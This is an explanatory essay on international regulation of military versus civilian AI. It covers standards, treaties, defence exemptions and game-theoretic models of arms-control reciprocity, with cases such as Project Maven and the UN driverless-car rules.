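# Why military AI is harder to regulate internationally than civilian AI, and the case for a nuclear-style agreement

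## Military AI, civilian AI and the kinds of international agreement

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for any purpose, from planning supplies to controlling weapons. Much of it is the same technology that hospitals, banks and factories buy. An image-recognition model can learn from labelled examples to mark possible tumours on medical scans or vehicles in drone footage. In the European Union, a model that reads medical scans falls under the AI Act, which sets common requirements for all 27 member states. A model that finds military targets does not, because the Act's *Recital 24* excludes AI systems insofar as they are sold or used for military, defence or national security purposes.

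The Pentagon began Project Maven in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone surveillance footage. The current version draws yellow boxes around possible targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to strikes that such software helps to plan, but no treaty specifically limits military AI. UN-backed talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 with a decision to continue talking until 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

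### What armed forces use AI for

The consequences of a software error differ enormously from one use to another. Most of the well-documented examples are American, because Pentagon officials discuss their programmes publicly far more than Chinese or Russian officials do.

Office work matters least, because a bad draft wastes only a few hours of someone's time. The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 to give staff secure versions of commercial chatbots. It first offered only Google's Gemini, and added ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August 2026. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the platform had 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million. Its obvious use is routine paperwork in personnel, contracting and logistics. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes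 officials also using it to write reports to Congress.

Mistakes in logistics and maintenance are more serious, because they can leave a unit short of shells or keep aircraft on the ground. Predictive maintenance software estimates from sensor readings when a part is likely to fail, so mechanics can replace it beforehand. The Pentagon has also extended the Maven Smart System, the platform that grew out of Project Maven, to supply chains, force readiness and budgeting. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the 2026 war with Iran had exposed a need for a better view of munitions stocks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*.

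An error in intelligence analysis can come close to causing military action before anyone notices it. In spring 2026 an analyst at US Special Operations Command entered information about a Chinese ship's cargo into a chatbot, which combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and wrongly linked the cargo to a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to format the finding as an official intelligence report, then circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air when officials looked at the report more closely and found the mistake. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* retells the story from CNN, which uncovered it through unnamed sources. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

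Decision-support systems also recommend actions, but formally leave the decision to a person. Maven, the leading example, finds possible targets and proposes which aircraft or munition to assign to each. An American vice admiral said in March 2026 that it can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, which would give a single reviewer 3.6 seconds for each. Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that the number of users had doubled since January, and that Stanley credited the system with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the Iran war, or about 340 a day. Maven also tracks munitions stocks, so a rule separating harmless from dangerous military AI would have to distinguish between functions of the same software.

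An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The idea predates the current wave of AI. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the 1990s, circles an area until it detects a radar signal, then dives onto the emitter. Image recognition widens the possible targets from radars to anything identifiable on camera. According to ABC News, activists say armed drones able to strike independently have already appeared in a few conflict zones, though armed forces have not fielded them widely.

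Nuclear command and control comprises the people, sensors, communications and procedures by which a state detects a nuclear attack and orders the launch of its own weapons. Early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible missile launches, and Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, expects that AI could change how those systems process and verify information and present it to decision-makers. The Soviet Union went further with Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, a system designed to pass on a launch order if an attack had killed the leadership. In the United States, nuclear uses of AI are currently secondary to planning, intelligence and office work, according to Paul Scharre and Michael Depp in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, though they mention the cybersecurity of nuclear networks as one exception. But Robin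 Geiss, who heads the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, said in ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) that AI is gradually entering early warning and reconnaissance, and that it is hard to say at which point people lose control.

### Four kinds of agreement

Governments that want common rules for any of this can choose among instruments that cost them very different amounts.

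A technical standard requires the least of states. It is a published specification that lets organisations in different countries build, test or manage something in the same way. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies issued in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems, including how it assesses their risks. Companies do most of the work of complying, and governments can choose whether to refer to the standard in their laws or purchasing rules. Standards are one tool of harmonisation, which means making different countries' rules, standards or tests the same or compatible.

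A political declaration is a public promise without legal force. In 2023 the United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which commits its supporters to keep military AI within international law and under a responsible human chain of command. UN Web TV's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* describes it as a set of ten measures, which the supporting states put into practice through expert exchanges and shared training. A government that endorses the declaration does not have to admit inspectors, and it risks only embarrassment if it falls short.

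Governments may refuse to sign even a non-binding agreement, where the only penalty for breaking it is embarrassment. At a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a non-binding list of 20 principles. The United States and China did not sign, although the United States had endorsed a vaguer text at an earlier summit. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*, in The Straits Times, reports that Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies.

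Confidence-building measures lower the risk of misunderstanding without limiting anyone's weapons. The standard example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. American leaders used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to keep the Soviet Union from misreading events (War on the Rocks, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026). A state has to staff the line, answer it, and give up a little secrecy when it is tempted not to. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create a similar channel for AI incidents, which the White House calls "super intelligence" incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

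A party to a binding arms control treaty must give up or forgo a capability, write the limit into its own law, and accept verification, the process of gathering and assessing evidence of its compliance. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. It expired in February 2026.

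*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, distinguishes agreements by the stage at which they restrict a weapon. Some block access to the underlying technology, as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does, while others ban developing or producing the weapon, cap its numbers, or set rules for its use in war. Blocking access is not an option for AI, because every large company already has the technology. The study, which reviews attempts at arms control since antiquity, also found that an agreement's legal status had little or no bearing on whether it worked. States broke binding treaties in both world wars, and they have kept some informal understandings for decades. Fear that the other side would respond in kind restrained them more than the law did. Making a treaty on military AI legally binding would therefore not be enough for it to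 succeed.

### Shared harm and private advantage

The high stakes often cited as the reason military AI is hard to regulate include both shared harm and private advantage. Shared harm is what all sides lose if a use of AI goes wrong, as in an accidental nuclear war, and it gives governments a reason to agree. Private advantage is what one side gains over its rival by using a capability that the rival has given up, and it gives each government a reason to stay out of an agreement, or to sign and cheat.

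States can have reason both to ban a technology, because it endangers them all, and to build it first, because it would give them an advantage over their rivals. Nuclear-armed submarines deter attack because an enemy cannot find them all, so some would survive a first strike and could retaliate. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* considers the possibility that future AI could locate these submarines, for instance by piecing together faint traces from many sensors. The first state to manage this would gain an enormous advantage. Its rival, afraid of losing the force it relies on for retaliation, would have a reason to launch early in a crisis, and both countries might then be destroyed.

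A machine with the authority to launch nuclear weapons could do as much harm as one that hunts submarines, but a state gains little from it if its human chain of command can survive an attack and respond in time. In November 2024 the United States and China publicly agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They have reached no such understanding about hunting submarines. Both cases concern nuclear war, so the size of the catastrophe cannot explain the difference. The advantage a state gains for itself is the more plausible reason.

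The history of older weapons fits this reading. CNAS weighs a weapon's military value against its "horribleness", which is broader than shared harm because it includes cruel injuries to soldiers and the killing of civilians as well as the danger of instability. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than chemical ones, yet the states that have them have refused to give them up because no other weapon can do what they do. Chemical weapons also have some military value, if only because they force enemy troops to fight in masks and protective suits. Most states have still refrained from using them, judging that the advantage was not worth the suffering and the likely retaliation. CNAS concludes that military value is the most important influence on whether states want arms control.

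These considerations suggest that agreement may be easiest at the two ends of the range of military uses and hardest in between. At the lower end, a state gives up little by accepting a common rule, so it has no strong reason to refuse. At the upper end, a failure would be so catastrophic for everyone that even rivals should prefer a limit, provided that it does not take away a large advantage. The uses in the middle help to win wars, and their failures, though serious, seem survivable to the governments deciding on those uses. The table gives a rough first placement of uses along this range.

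| Military use | Shared harm if it fails | Private advantage | Expected prospects for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | Very small | Small | Good |
| Logistics and maintenance | Small | Small to moderate | Fairly good |
| Intelligence analysis | Moderate, but an error can start a crisis | Large | Poor |
| Decision support, including targeting | Serious | Large | Poor |
| Autonomous weapons | Serious | Large, though unproven at scale | Poor |
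| Nuclear command and control | Catastrophic | Small for automated launch, possibly large for better warning | Good for launch decisions, doubtful for the rest |

Several of these entries are open to challenge. Better logistics gives an army a military advantage by letting it fight for longer, and the good prospects in the bottom row depend on keeping the launch decision separate from the warning systems that inform it. The hypothesis would be hard to defend if states failed to agree even on standards for maintenance software, or if the major powers accepted and complied with a binding limit on AI targeting.

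Vague promises are weak evidence either way, because governments can make them about any use while giving up almost nothing. In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, a principle that on its face covers the whole middle of the table. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this would work in practice. A better test is whether a state accepts a rule that requires it to change what its armed forces do.

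## Why states align civilian AI rules and exempt defence

Governments have accepted rules of that kind for civilian AI, sometimes alongside their rivals, mainly because of trade. A company that sells diagnostic software in ten countries with ten different sets of rules has to test and document it ten times, and may decide the smaller markets don't justify the work.

### The coordination game

Suppose an American and a European regulator must each choose a safety standard for the same product. Each prefers its own standard, because its companies already meet it and its officials know how to enforce it. But if they choose different standards, manufacturers must build and test two versions, and both economies lose. Game theorists call this a coordination game. The numbers below are only illustrative, and the American payoff comes first in each cell.

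| | Europe applies the American standard | Europe applies the European standard |
|---|---|---|
| United States applies the American standard | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| United States applies the European standard | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Once both sides have adopted the American standard, Europe's payoff would fall from 2 to 0 if it went back to its own, and the United States' payoff would fall from 3 to 0 if it left. Neither has a reason to break the agreement, so neither needs inspectors to check that the other complies. The hard bargaining comes earlier, over whose standard to adopt. With weapons, however, a state can often gain by breaking a limit that its rival keeps, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

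The result depends on how much each side needs the other's market. If the United States would get a payoff of 2.5 when each side keeps its own standard, it would welcome a common American standard, worth 3, but refuse a common European one, worth 2. Countries with huge home markets need foreign markets less, so they can hold out for their own standard.

The EU AI Act shows that states have an incentive to align civilian AI rules but must bargain over them. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary, explains that the EU acted partly because it feared that member states would adopt diverging AI rules. The Act still took more than three years to go from first draft to signed law, with disputes over everything from its scope to its enforcement.

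The game also models only governments, but companies can profit by falsely claiming to meet a standard. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. European authorities had approved the cars, and American regulators exposed the fraud in 2015. Civilian rules therefore need someone to check the products, even where governments have no wish to cheat each other.

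### Medical software

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) is a voluntary group whose members include the regulators of the United States, China, the EU, Russia and Japan. Its working groups draft technical documents. After the forum publishes a final version, each regulator decides whether to follow it, which may take a year or more.

In January 2025 the forum finalised ten principles for developing medical devices that use machine learning, including that developers should understand the product's intended use. Al-Faruque and Mezher (2025), in *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents*, noted that the list was practically identical to one that the United States, Britain and Canada had published in 2021. The other members had in effect accepted a standard that these three wrote. According to IMDRF (2026), nine of the twelve members, including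 China, reported by September 2026 that they had fully implemented the principles. Australia had partly implemented them, and Brazil and Russia had not.

Adoption does not closely follow alliances. The United States and China have both adopted the forum's common table of contents for applications to sell most kinds of medical device, while the EU, Japan and Britain have not. China and Russia have not implemented a common data set that regulators can use to tell each other about devices that malfunction or harm patients. The document defining it dates only from 2024 and the forum gives no reasons, so the delay may be administrative. But rivals may also find it easier to share definitions than records of what went wrong.

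Nobody audits what the regulators report about themselves, and a regulator that ignores the forum's principles faces no penalty, although manufacturers in its country may have to prepare extra paperwork to sell abroad. National authorities such as the US Food and Drug Administration do the serious checking. They examine a manufacturer's evidence and can refuse to let a device onto the market or order it off, so a company that breaks the rules can lose its sales in that country.

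In April 2026 the forum published a draft guide to managing AI devices from planning to retirement, IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026). The draft covers problems such as clinicians who trust the software over their own judgement, and models that perform worse as the patient population changes. It states that it is not regulation and does not imply that national regulations are converging. Countries can use some or all of its concepts while their laws remain different.

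### Driverless cars

Vehicle regulators have gone much further. In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), a UN body, approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. A manufacturer must run an audited safety management system and show, through simulation, track tests and road trials, that its driving system poses no unreasonable risk. The driving system must perform at least as well as a competent human, and the manufacturer must keep monitoring and reporting its performance after sale, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

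Countries voted twice on identical rules for self-driving cars because two treaties cover them. More than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement took part in one vote and backed the rules unanimously. In the other, 13 countries, including the United States, China and Canada, added the rules to a 1998 agreement. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, only the 1958 agreement requires parties to accept one another's approvals.

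Under the 1958 system, as set out in the current treaty text (United Nations, 2016), a carmaker applies to one country's approval authority. That authority, or a testing laboratory it has appointed, checks a car model against the UN regulation and grants a "type approval". The carmaker then certifies that every car it sells is identical to the approved one. All the other countries applying the regulation must let the car onto their markets without further tests or documents. They may keep their own national rules, but they must accept the UN approval as an alternative.

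Any of these countries can check the cars on its own roads. If it finds cars that do not conform, it informs the authority that approved them, which must get the fault corrected. If a car fails a technical requirement, the approving authority must also warn every other party, and each may ban the car's sale and use until the manufacturer fixes it. The manufacturer normally has three months to do so. If the fault remains after that, the approving authority must withdraw its approval, temporarily or permanently, unless it has obtained a single extension of up to three more months, which any other country applying the regulation can block.

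So a breach can shut a carmaker out of dozens of markets at once. A government that wants to leave faces a much milder procedure. With a year's notice, it can stop applying one regulation or quit the whole agreement. The drafters could make leaving easy because a country that leaves gives up its carmakers' automatic access to markets abroad.

The United States road safety agency leads the American delegation at the State Department's request, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The United States has the same text as the Europeans but does not automatically recognise foreign approvals, so neither a European nor a Chinese approval gives access to the American market. Rivalry is only part of the explanation, since Canada is also outside the 1958 agreement and American law has long relied on manufacturers to certify their own vehicles instead of seeking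 approval first.

The rules are not yet in force under the 1958 agreement. The UN sent the draft, which will become Regulation 185, to the parties on 30 July 2026. It will take effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, according to the United Nations (2026). Blocking it would require objections from at least 13 of the 62 parties, and the earliest it can take effect is the end of January 2027. Officials and manufacturers already held a first workshop on 15 October on how to apply the regulation and its counterpart under the 1998 agreement. The workshop's minutes are on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules.

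### Management standards

ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI systems, depends almost entirely on private auditors. A company seeking certification hires a certification body, which examines how the company assesses risks, assigns responsibility and monitors its systems. An accreditation body assesses the certifier. In July 2025 the standards organisations added ISO/IEC 42006, which sets out what these auditors must know and how they must work (ISO, 2025).

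The arrangement works easily across borders. BSI (2026), a British certifier, announced in March 2026 that American, British and Dutch bodies had accredited it to audit companies against the standard. Australia adopted the text word for word as a national standard in February 2024, according to Standards Australia's *Spotlight on*. China issued its own version, *GB/T 45081-2024* (2024), that November. By then, a Chinese certifier had already given Alibaba Cloud a certificate, which CQC (2024) described as the first from any member of an international network of certifiers. The Chinese government's international action plan for AI also includes agreeing on shared standards through ISO, IEC and the UN's telecommunications agency, according to SESEC's *China AI Policies and Standardizations* (2025).

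Unless a law or contract requires certification, a company that fails its audit loses only the certificate and perhaps the customers who insist on one. The certificate also covers how an organisation manages AI, not the safety of any particular product. This helps to explain why the standard has spread so easily between rivals. Alibaba Cloud, for example, can meet it without showing an American competitor or the American government how its models work.

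### The defence exemptions

The EU sets common market rules for AI but exempts purely military uses. Article 2(3) of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes only AI sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies whether the user is a ministry or a private contractor. The article also preserves member states' own powers over national security.

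The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, also exempted defence from its binding AI treaty, the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Article 3(4) reads: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." The treaty is a little stricter on national security. Governments need not apply it to AI that protects their security interests, but they must still use such AI in line with international law, including human rights law.

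The official reasons mostly concern who has the authority to make rules. Recital 24 of the EU AI Act cites Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and adds that public international law already governs defence policy. The Slovenian government had offered a justification for the military exclusion in a compromise text while it chaired the negotiations between member states (ECNL, 2022). The defence exemption in the Council of Europe's AI treaty reuses a phrase from the organisation's founding Statute of 1949, according to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024). That phrase is older than the field of AI, so it cannot be evidence of what governments think about military AI in particular.

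Secrecy is another reason to exempt defence, though neither exemption mentions it. EU law has long allowed a member state to withhold information if it believes disclosure would harm its essential security interests. The AI Act gives regulators access to the documentation and training data of high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, to their source code. If those powers covered a targeting system, officials outside the armed forces could see what a country knows about enemy vehicles and about the weaknesses of its own software.

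The Council of Europe's treaty would have exposed far less. Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, its parties report on what they have done. They also meet to discuss problems, but they face no inspections or fines. Governments still exempted defence, so fear of intrusive checks is a poor explanation for the exemption, and legal habit is a better one.

Legal authority explains why these two texts leave out defence, but not why governments have failed to write a military rule elsewhere. Governments that wanted common military rules could have negotiated them at the UN talks in Geneva, which have a mandate to discuss autonomous weapons and no clause excluding defence. After more than a decade, those talks have produced no binding limit.

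Before negotiators had settled either text, campaigners against autonomous weapons warned that the two exemptions together would leave a huge regulatory gap. Stop Killer Robots' *What are the AI Act and the Council of Europe Convention* added that some rules would still apply. The laws of war do, but they do not require a supplier to show a regulator any test results before an army buys its software.

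### Where the exemption leaks

Armies increasingly buy the same AI products as everyone else, which makes exempt military AI hard to separate cleanly from regulated civilian AI. The chatbots on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform are all also on sale to the European public.

Since August 2025 the AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to document how they built and tested them. Google and OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary code of practice on meeting these duties, and xAI, which makes Grok, signed its chapter on safety and security. A model on general sale is not "exclusively" military, so the Act covers its release in Europe even if an army is among the customers, though the army's own use remains exempt. The Council of Europe's treaty likewise covers dual-use systems insofar as their intended uses are unrelated to national security, according to its explanatory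 report.

The Pentagon therefore benefits from some European safety rules that the United States never negotiated or accepted. Its suppliers comply because they want European customers, which is an example of the coordination game. The benefit is limited because the code of practice covers dangers such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, but not whether a chatbot can reliably analyse intelligence, the task at which one failed in the case of the Chinese ship. A company could also avoid the European rules by building a separate model for military customers only.

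Domestic security work also makes it harder to separate exempt uses from regulated ones. A counter-terrorism unit may use the same face-recognition software as the ordinary police, whose work the AI Act does cover. According to Verfassungsblog, an academic site on constitutional law, national security is hard to distinguish from public security in practice, which is likely to create legal uncertainty.

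### How far civilian coordination goes

Governments also refuse to sign statements on civilian AI, so the contrast with military AI is easy to exaggerate. China did not sign the intergovernmental statement at the Seoul AI summit in 2024, although the Chinese developer Zhipu AI joined the companies' pledges there. At the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, China signed the final declaration, but the United States and Britain did not. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris meeting that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. That September, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected international bodies' attempts to put AI under centralised control and global governance.

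Nine months later the same administration voted for the global rules on driverless cars. The two positions can be reconciled. The Paris text was a broad statement about how the world should develop AI, and signing it would have brought the United States no obvious commercial benefit. The vehicle rules cover one product that its industry wants to export, and they leave Washington free to decide how to apply them.

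The vehicle rules are hard to compare with the military principles that the United States and China declined to sign in A Coruña, because the former are technical rules for one product and the latter are a general statement about a whole field. A fairer comparison for the A Coruña principles is the Paris statement, which the United States also refused to sign. The vehicle rules are closer to the technical standards that exist between allied armed forces. Some of the gap that people attribute to military use therefore comes from comparing different kinds of text. The remaining gap is still considerable, because no military equivalent of the 1958 agreement lets rivals accept each other's approvals or lets one country force a correction by banning another's defective product.

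The United States and China share much of the same vocabulary for AI risks and policies. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, in their original languages. The researchers sorted 430 quotations by the risk or policy each discussed, then judged how far the two countries agreed. The overlap was strong on two risks, unreliable systems and users being told too little about how a system works. It was moderate on most others, including bias, weak cybersecurity and dangerous capabilities such as help in making chemical weapons.

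The two countries agreed less about what to do, especially when it meant imposing duties on someone. Both favoured consulting companies and outside experts, and using AI itself to improve safety. They agreed only moderately on testing models, outside audits and licensing, and weakly on legal liability, risk assessments and what developers must disclose. Their shared concerns were not always stable either. A Chinese draft standard from 2024 mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft dropped it.

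Siddiqui and colleagues also relied on discussion among themselves rather than formally measuring how consistently different readers classified the same passage. They collected the documents in April 2024, before the change of government in the United States. Of the 189 American quotations, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. Siddiqui and colleagues expected American interest in technical standards bodies to survive the change of government, and the 2026 vote on driverless cars suggests that it did.

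## How military advantage weakens reciprocity

Limits on weapons, unlike shared product standards, must be backed by a threat, because a state that secretly keeps a weapon its rival has given up may win a war with it. Reciprocity usually provides that threat. Each side complies because the other does, and expects the other to respond in kind if it cheats. The threat of a response deters cheating only if the gain from cheating is small enough, and discovery fast enough, for the response to hurt.

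### The security dilemma

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argued that two states can end up in an arms race even if neither wants to attack the other, because many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. A navy built for defense can threaten other countries in a way that bars on a window don't threaten the neighbors. Before the First World War, Britain needed a fleet large enough to protect its shipping, and the same fleet could cut off Germany's trade and colonies. When Germany built a powerful navy too, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, complained that it could open the way for the German army to conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis agreed that the German navy was aimed at Britain, but thought the British overlooked how threatening their own navy looked to Germany.

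Much military AI is likewise useful for both defense and attack. For example, software that finds tanks in drone footage helps an army stop an invasion or carry one out.

Jervis quotes a British army memo from 1903 that ranked the outcomes of a contest of this kind. Britain and Russia were each considering a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only one country built it, that country would gain a considerable advantage, but if both did, the advantages would cancel out and both would waste their money. The memo concluded that Britain should build. It never mentioned the possibility that neither country would, an omission that Jervis said strongly biased the analysis.

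The four outcomes, including the one the memo left out, form a prisoner's dilemma. In an arms agreement, each state either keeps the limit or breaks it, and its payoff depends on what its rival does:

- T, the temptation, is what a state gets by cheating alone.
- R is what each gets from mutual restraint.
- P is what each gets when both arm.
- S is what a state gets if it keeps the limit while its rival cheats.

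When two states agree to limit military AI, each does best if it cheats while its rival complies (T), followed by both complying (R), both cheating (P), and complying while its rival cheats (S). In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, the political scientist Axelrod (1984) gave these outcomes the values 5, 3, 1 and 0. Cheating therefore gets a state 5 instead of 3 if its rival complies, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival cheats. Since each state does better by cheating whatever the other does, both arm and get 1 each, although both could have had 3.

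Jervis thought that the cost of being exploited mattered most, because fear of it drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see what its rival does. When American officials debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents believed that the United States was strong enough to be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought that a Soviet lead would make catastrophe all but certain. A government that expects a rival's lead in military AI to be fatal, as those supporters expected of a Soviet lead, will find any limit hard to accept.

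### When the threat of retaliation is enough

Rivals usually meet more than once, which gives each a chance to punish the other. Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play the prisoner's dilemma against each other repeatedly. The winner, TIT FOR TAT, was the simplest of the 14 entries. It cooperated in the first round and then copied its opponent's previous move. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 62 entries, and TIT FOR TAT won again. It never outscored the opponent it was playing, but it drew enough cooperation from the others to earn the highest total.

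The threat of punishment matters more when a state gives more weight to the next round relative to the present one. This weight, δ (Axelrod's *w*), is below 1 because governments care less about distant benefits and because the relationship might end before the next round.

Suppose that a state responds to cheating by arming for good, a strategy that Axelrod calls permanent retaliation. If its rival always keeps the limit, the rival receives R in every round, worth R/(1−δ) in total. If the rival cheats and the state discovers this after L rounds, the rival receives T for L rounds and P from then on. The total is:

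T(1−δ^L)/(1−δ) + δ^L P/(1−δ)

Restraint pays if R/(1−δ) is at least as large as this sum. Multiplying both sides by (1−δ) and rearranging gives the condition:

δ^L ≥ (T−R)/(T−P)

The numerator is the cheater's gain in each round before discovery, compared with keeping the limit. The denominator is how far its payoff falls when the punishment begins. With L = 1, this is essentially the condition in Axelrod's notes. The table uses his values of R = 3 and P = 1, and varies the gain from cheating and the time it takes to discover. The last column shows the cheater's total payoff when δ is 0.9. Constant restraint yields 30 at the same δ.

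| Gain from cheating alone (T) | Rounds before discovery (L) | Lowest δ at which restraint pays | Total from cheating if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.50 | 14.0 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.84 | 23.8 |
| 21 | 1 | 0.90 | 30.0 |
| 21 | 4 | 0.97 | 78.8 |

In the first row, a government can care half as much about each round as about the one before and still have reason to comply. In the last row, it must value the next round almost as much as the present one. If governments discounted the future only because the relationship might collapse, the risk of collapse could be as high as 50% a round in the first row but would have to be below 3% in the last. Few governments could be that confident about their relations with a rival.

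Axelrod's definition of the game requires that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other, so R must exceed the average of T and S. If T is 21, the victim's payoff, S, must therefore be below −15. That is plausible for a decisive weapon, since one side's victory would be disastrous for the other. A very low S gives each state a strong defensive reason to arm first, even though S does not appear in the condition for restraint.

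Shared harm works in the opposite direction. If both sides having a weapon were so dangerous that P fell from 1 to −15, the threshold in the third row would drop from 0.90 to 0.50. A system that might start a nuclear war by accident also endangers the state that built it, which lowers T. Where cheating gains a state very little, little threat of punishment is needed. With T at 3.2, the threshold is 0.09 if discovery takes one round and 0.55 if it takes four. The model therefore gives some support to the idea that agreement is easiest at the two ends of the range, where a weapon gravely endangers both sides or cheating gains very little. But nobody has measured these payoffs for a real weapon, so the model can show only whether each change raises or lowers the threshold.

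Reciprocity can also weaken when mutual arming would be catastrophic. If the payoff from mutual arming (P) falls below the payoff from being exploited (S), the game becomes Chicken. Jervis explained that a player who expects the other to defect then does best to give in. Each side therefore has a reason to commit itself first and dare the other to respond. The victim's threat to arm in return becomes less credible, because arming would hurt the victim more than backing down. The risk of a shared catastrophe is a reason to want a limit, but a reckless government can also exploit its rival's fear of it.

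### When a lead cannot be undone

This reasoning assumes that the victim can catch up once it discovers the cheating, so that both sides then receive P, the payoff for mutual defection. Axelrod's basic game also assumes that neither player can eliminate the other. A decisive and lasting military lead breaks both assumptions, because the victim has no later round in which to punish the cheater.

If D, the cheater's payoff after discovery, replaces P in the condition, then with T = 5 and R = 3 the threshold is 0.50 when D is 1 and 0.67 when D is 2. Once D reaches 3, the threshold is 1, and no state that discounts the future at all has reason to comply. The cheater therefore needs only a head start that leaves it at least as well off in the ensuing arms race as it was under the agreement, even if it cannot conquer its rival. Axelrod similarly argued that an arms control agreement is stable only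 if violations come to light before they accumulate so far that the victim's response no longer removes the incentive to cheat.

Whether AI could give a state such a lead is a main point of disagreement. The record of commercial AI suggests that rivals catch up quickly. Lamberth and Scharre report in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that open-source equivalents of GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E came out 14 and 15 months after the originals. A rival about a year behind can still retaliate once it catches up, unless the leader has won a war by then. Rebuilding an army around a model also takes much longer than copying the model, so a military lead could outlast the commercial lead that produced it.

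Leaders' belief that one country will soon win the AI race can weaken reciprocity even if no decisive lead is possible. When players in a repeated game know which round will be the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, because nobody can punish them afterwards. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Leaders who are convinced that the race will soon be won are in effect playing a game with a known last round.

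The state that is ahead also runs a risk. Axelrod warned against trying to drive a rival into ruin, because the rival may strike while it still can. His example was Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. Japan's leaders knew that the United States was much stronger, but American sanctions were weakening their country, and they chose to fight at once rather than wait until their position got worse. A country that sees its rival approaching a decisive lead in AI could make the same choice.

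### Relative gains

Axelrod's players try to score as many points as possible and do not mind if an opponent scores more. Joseph Grieco thought this described states poorly. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), he argued that scholars who were hopeful about international institutions had misunderstood how strongly the absence of a world government discourages cooperation. Without one, a state has to protect itself, so it must consider both whether it gains from an agreement and who gains more. Open University teaching material quotes Grieco's view that states are "acutely sensitive" to any erosion of their position relative to others, and notes that this could lead the United States and China to give up gains in trade because they fear for their security.

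Concern about relative gains can destroy reciprocity even when the payoffs are modest. Suppose a state subtracts a share *k* of its rival's payoff from its own. With Axelrod's numbers, the threshold for restraint becomes (2+3*k*)/(4+*k*) if discovery takes one round. The threshold is 0.50 for a state that ignores its rival's score, 0.78 for one that counts each of its rival's points as half a point lost, and 1 for one that cares only about the difference between the two scores. This last state gains nothing from mutual restraint, because 3 points each leaves it no further ahead than 1 point each. Axelrod acknowledged in a note that the game is then no longer a prisoner's dilemma and that a player should always defect.

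This helps to explain why the same two governments can cooperate on driverless cars but not on targeting software. A common vehicle rule may help Chinese carmakers more than American ones, but the United States still gets safer roads and wider markets. When a rival improves its targeting software, the other country becomes less secure. The contrast is weaker for civilian technology that also builds military strength. In October 2022, for example, Washington restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, although American companies wanted to sell them.

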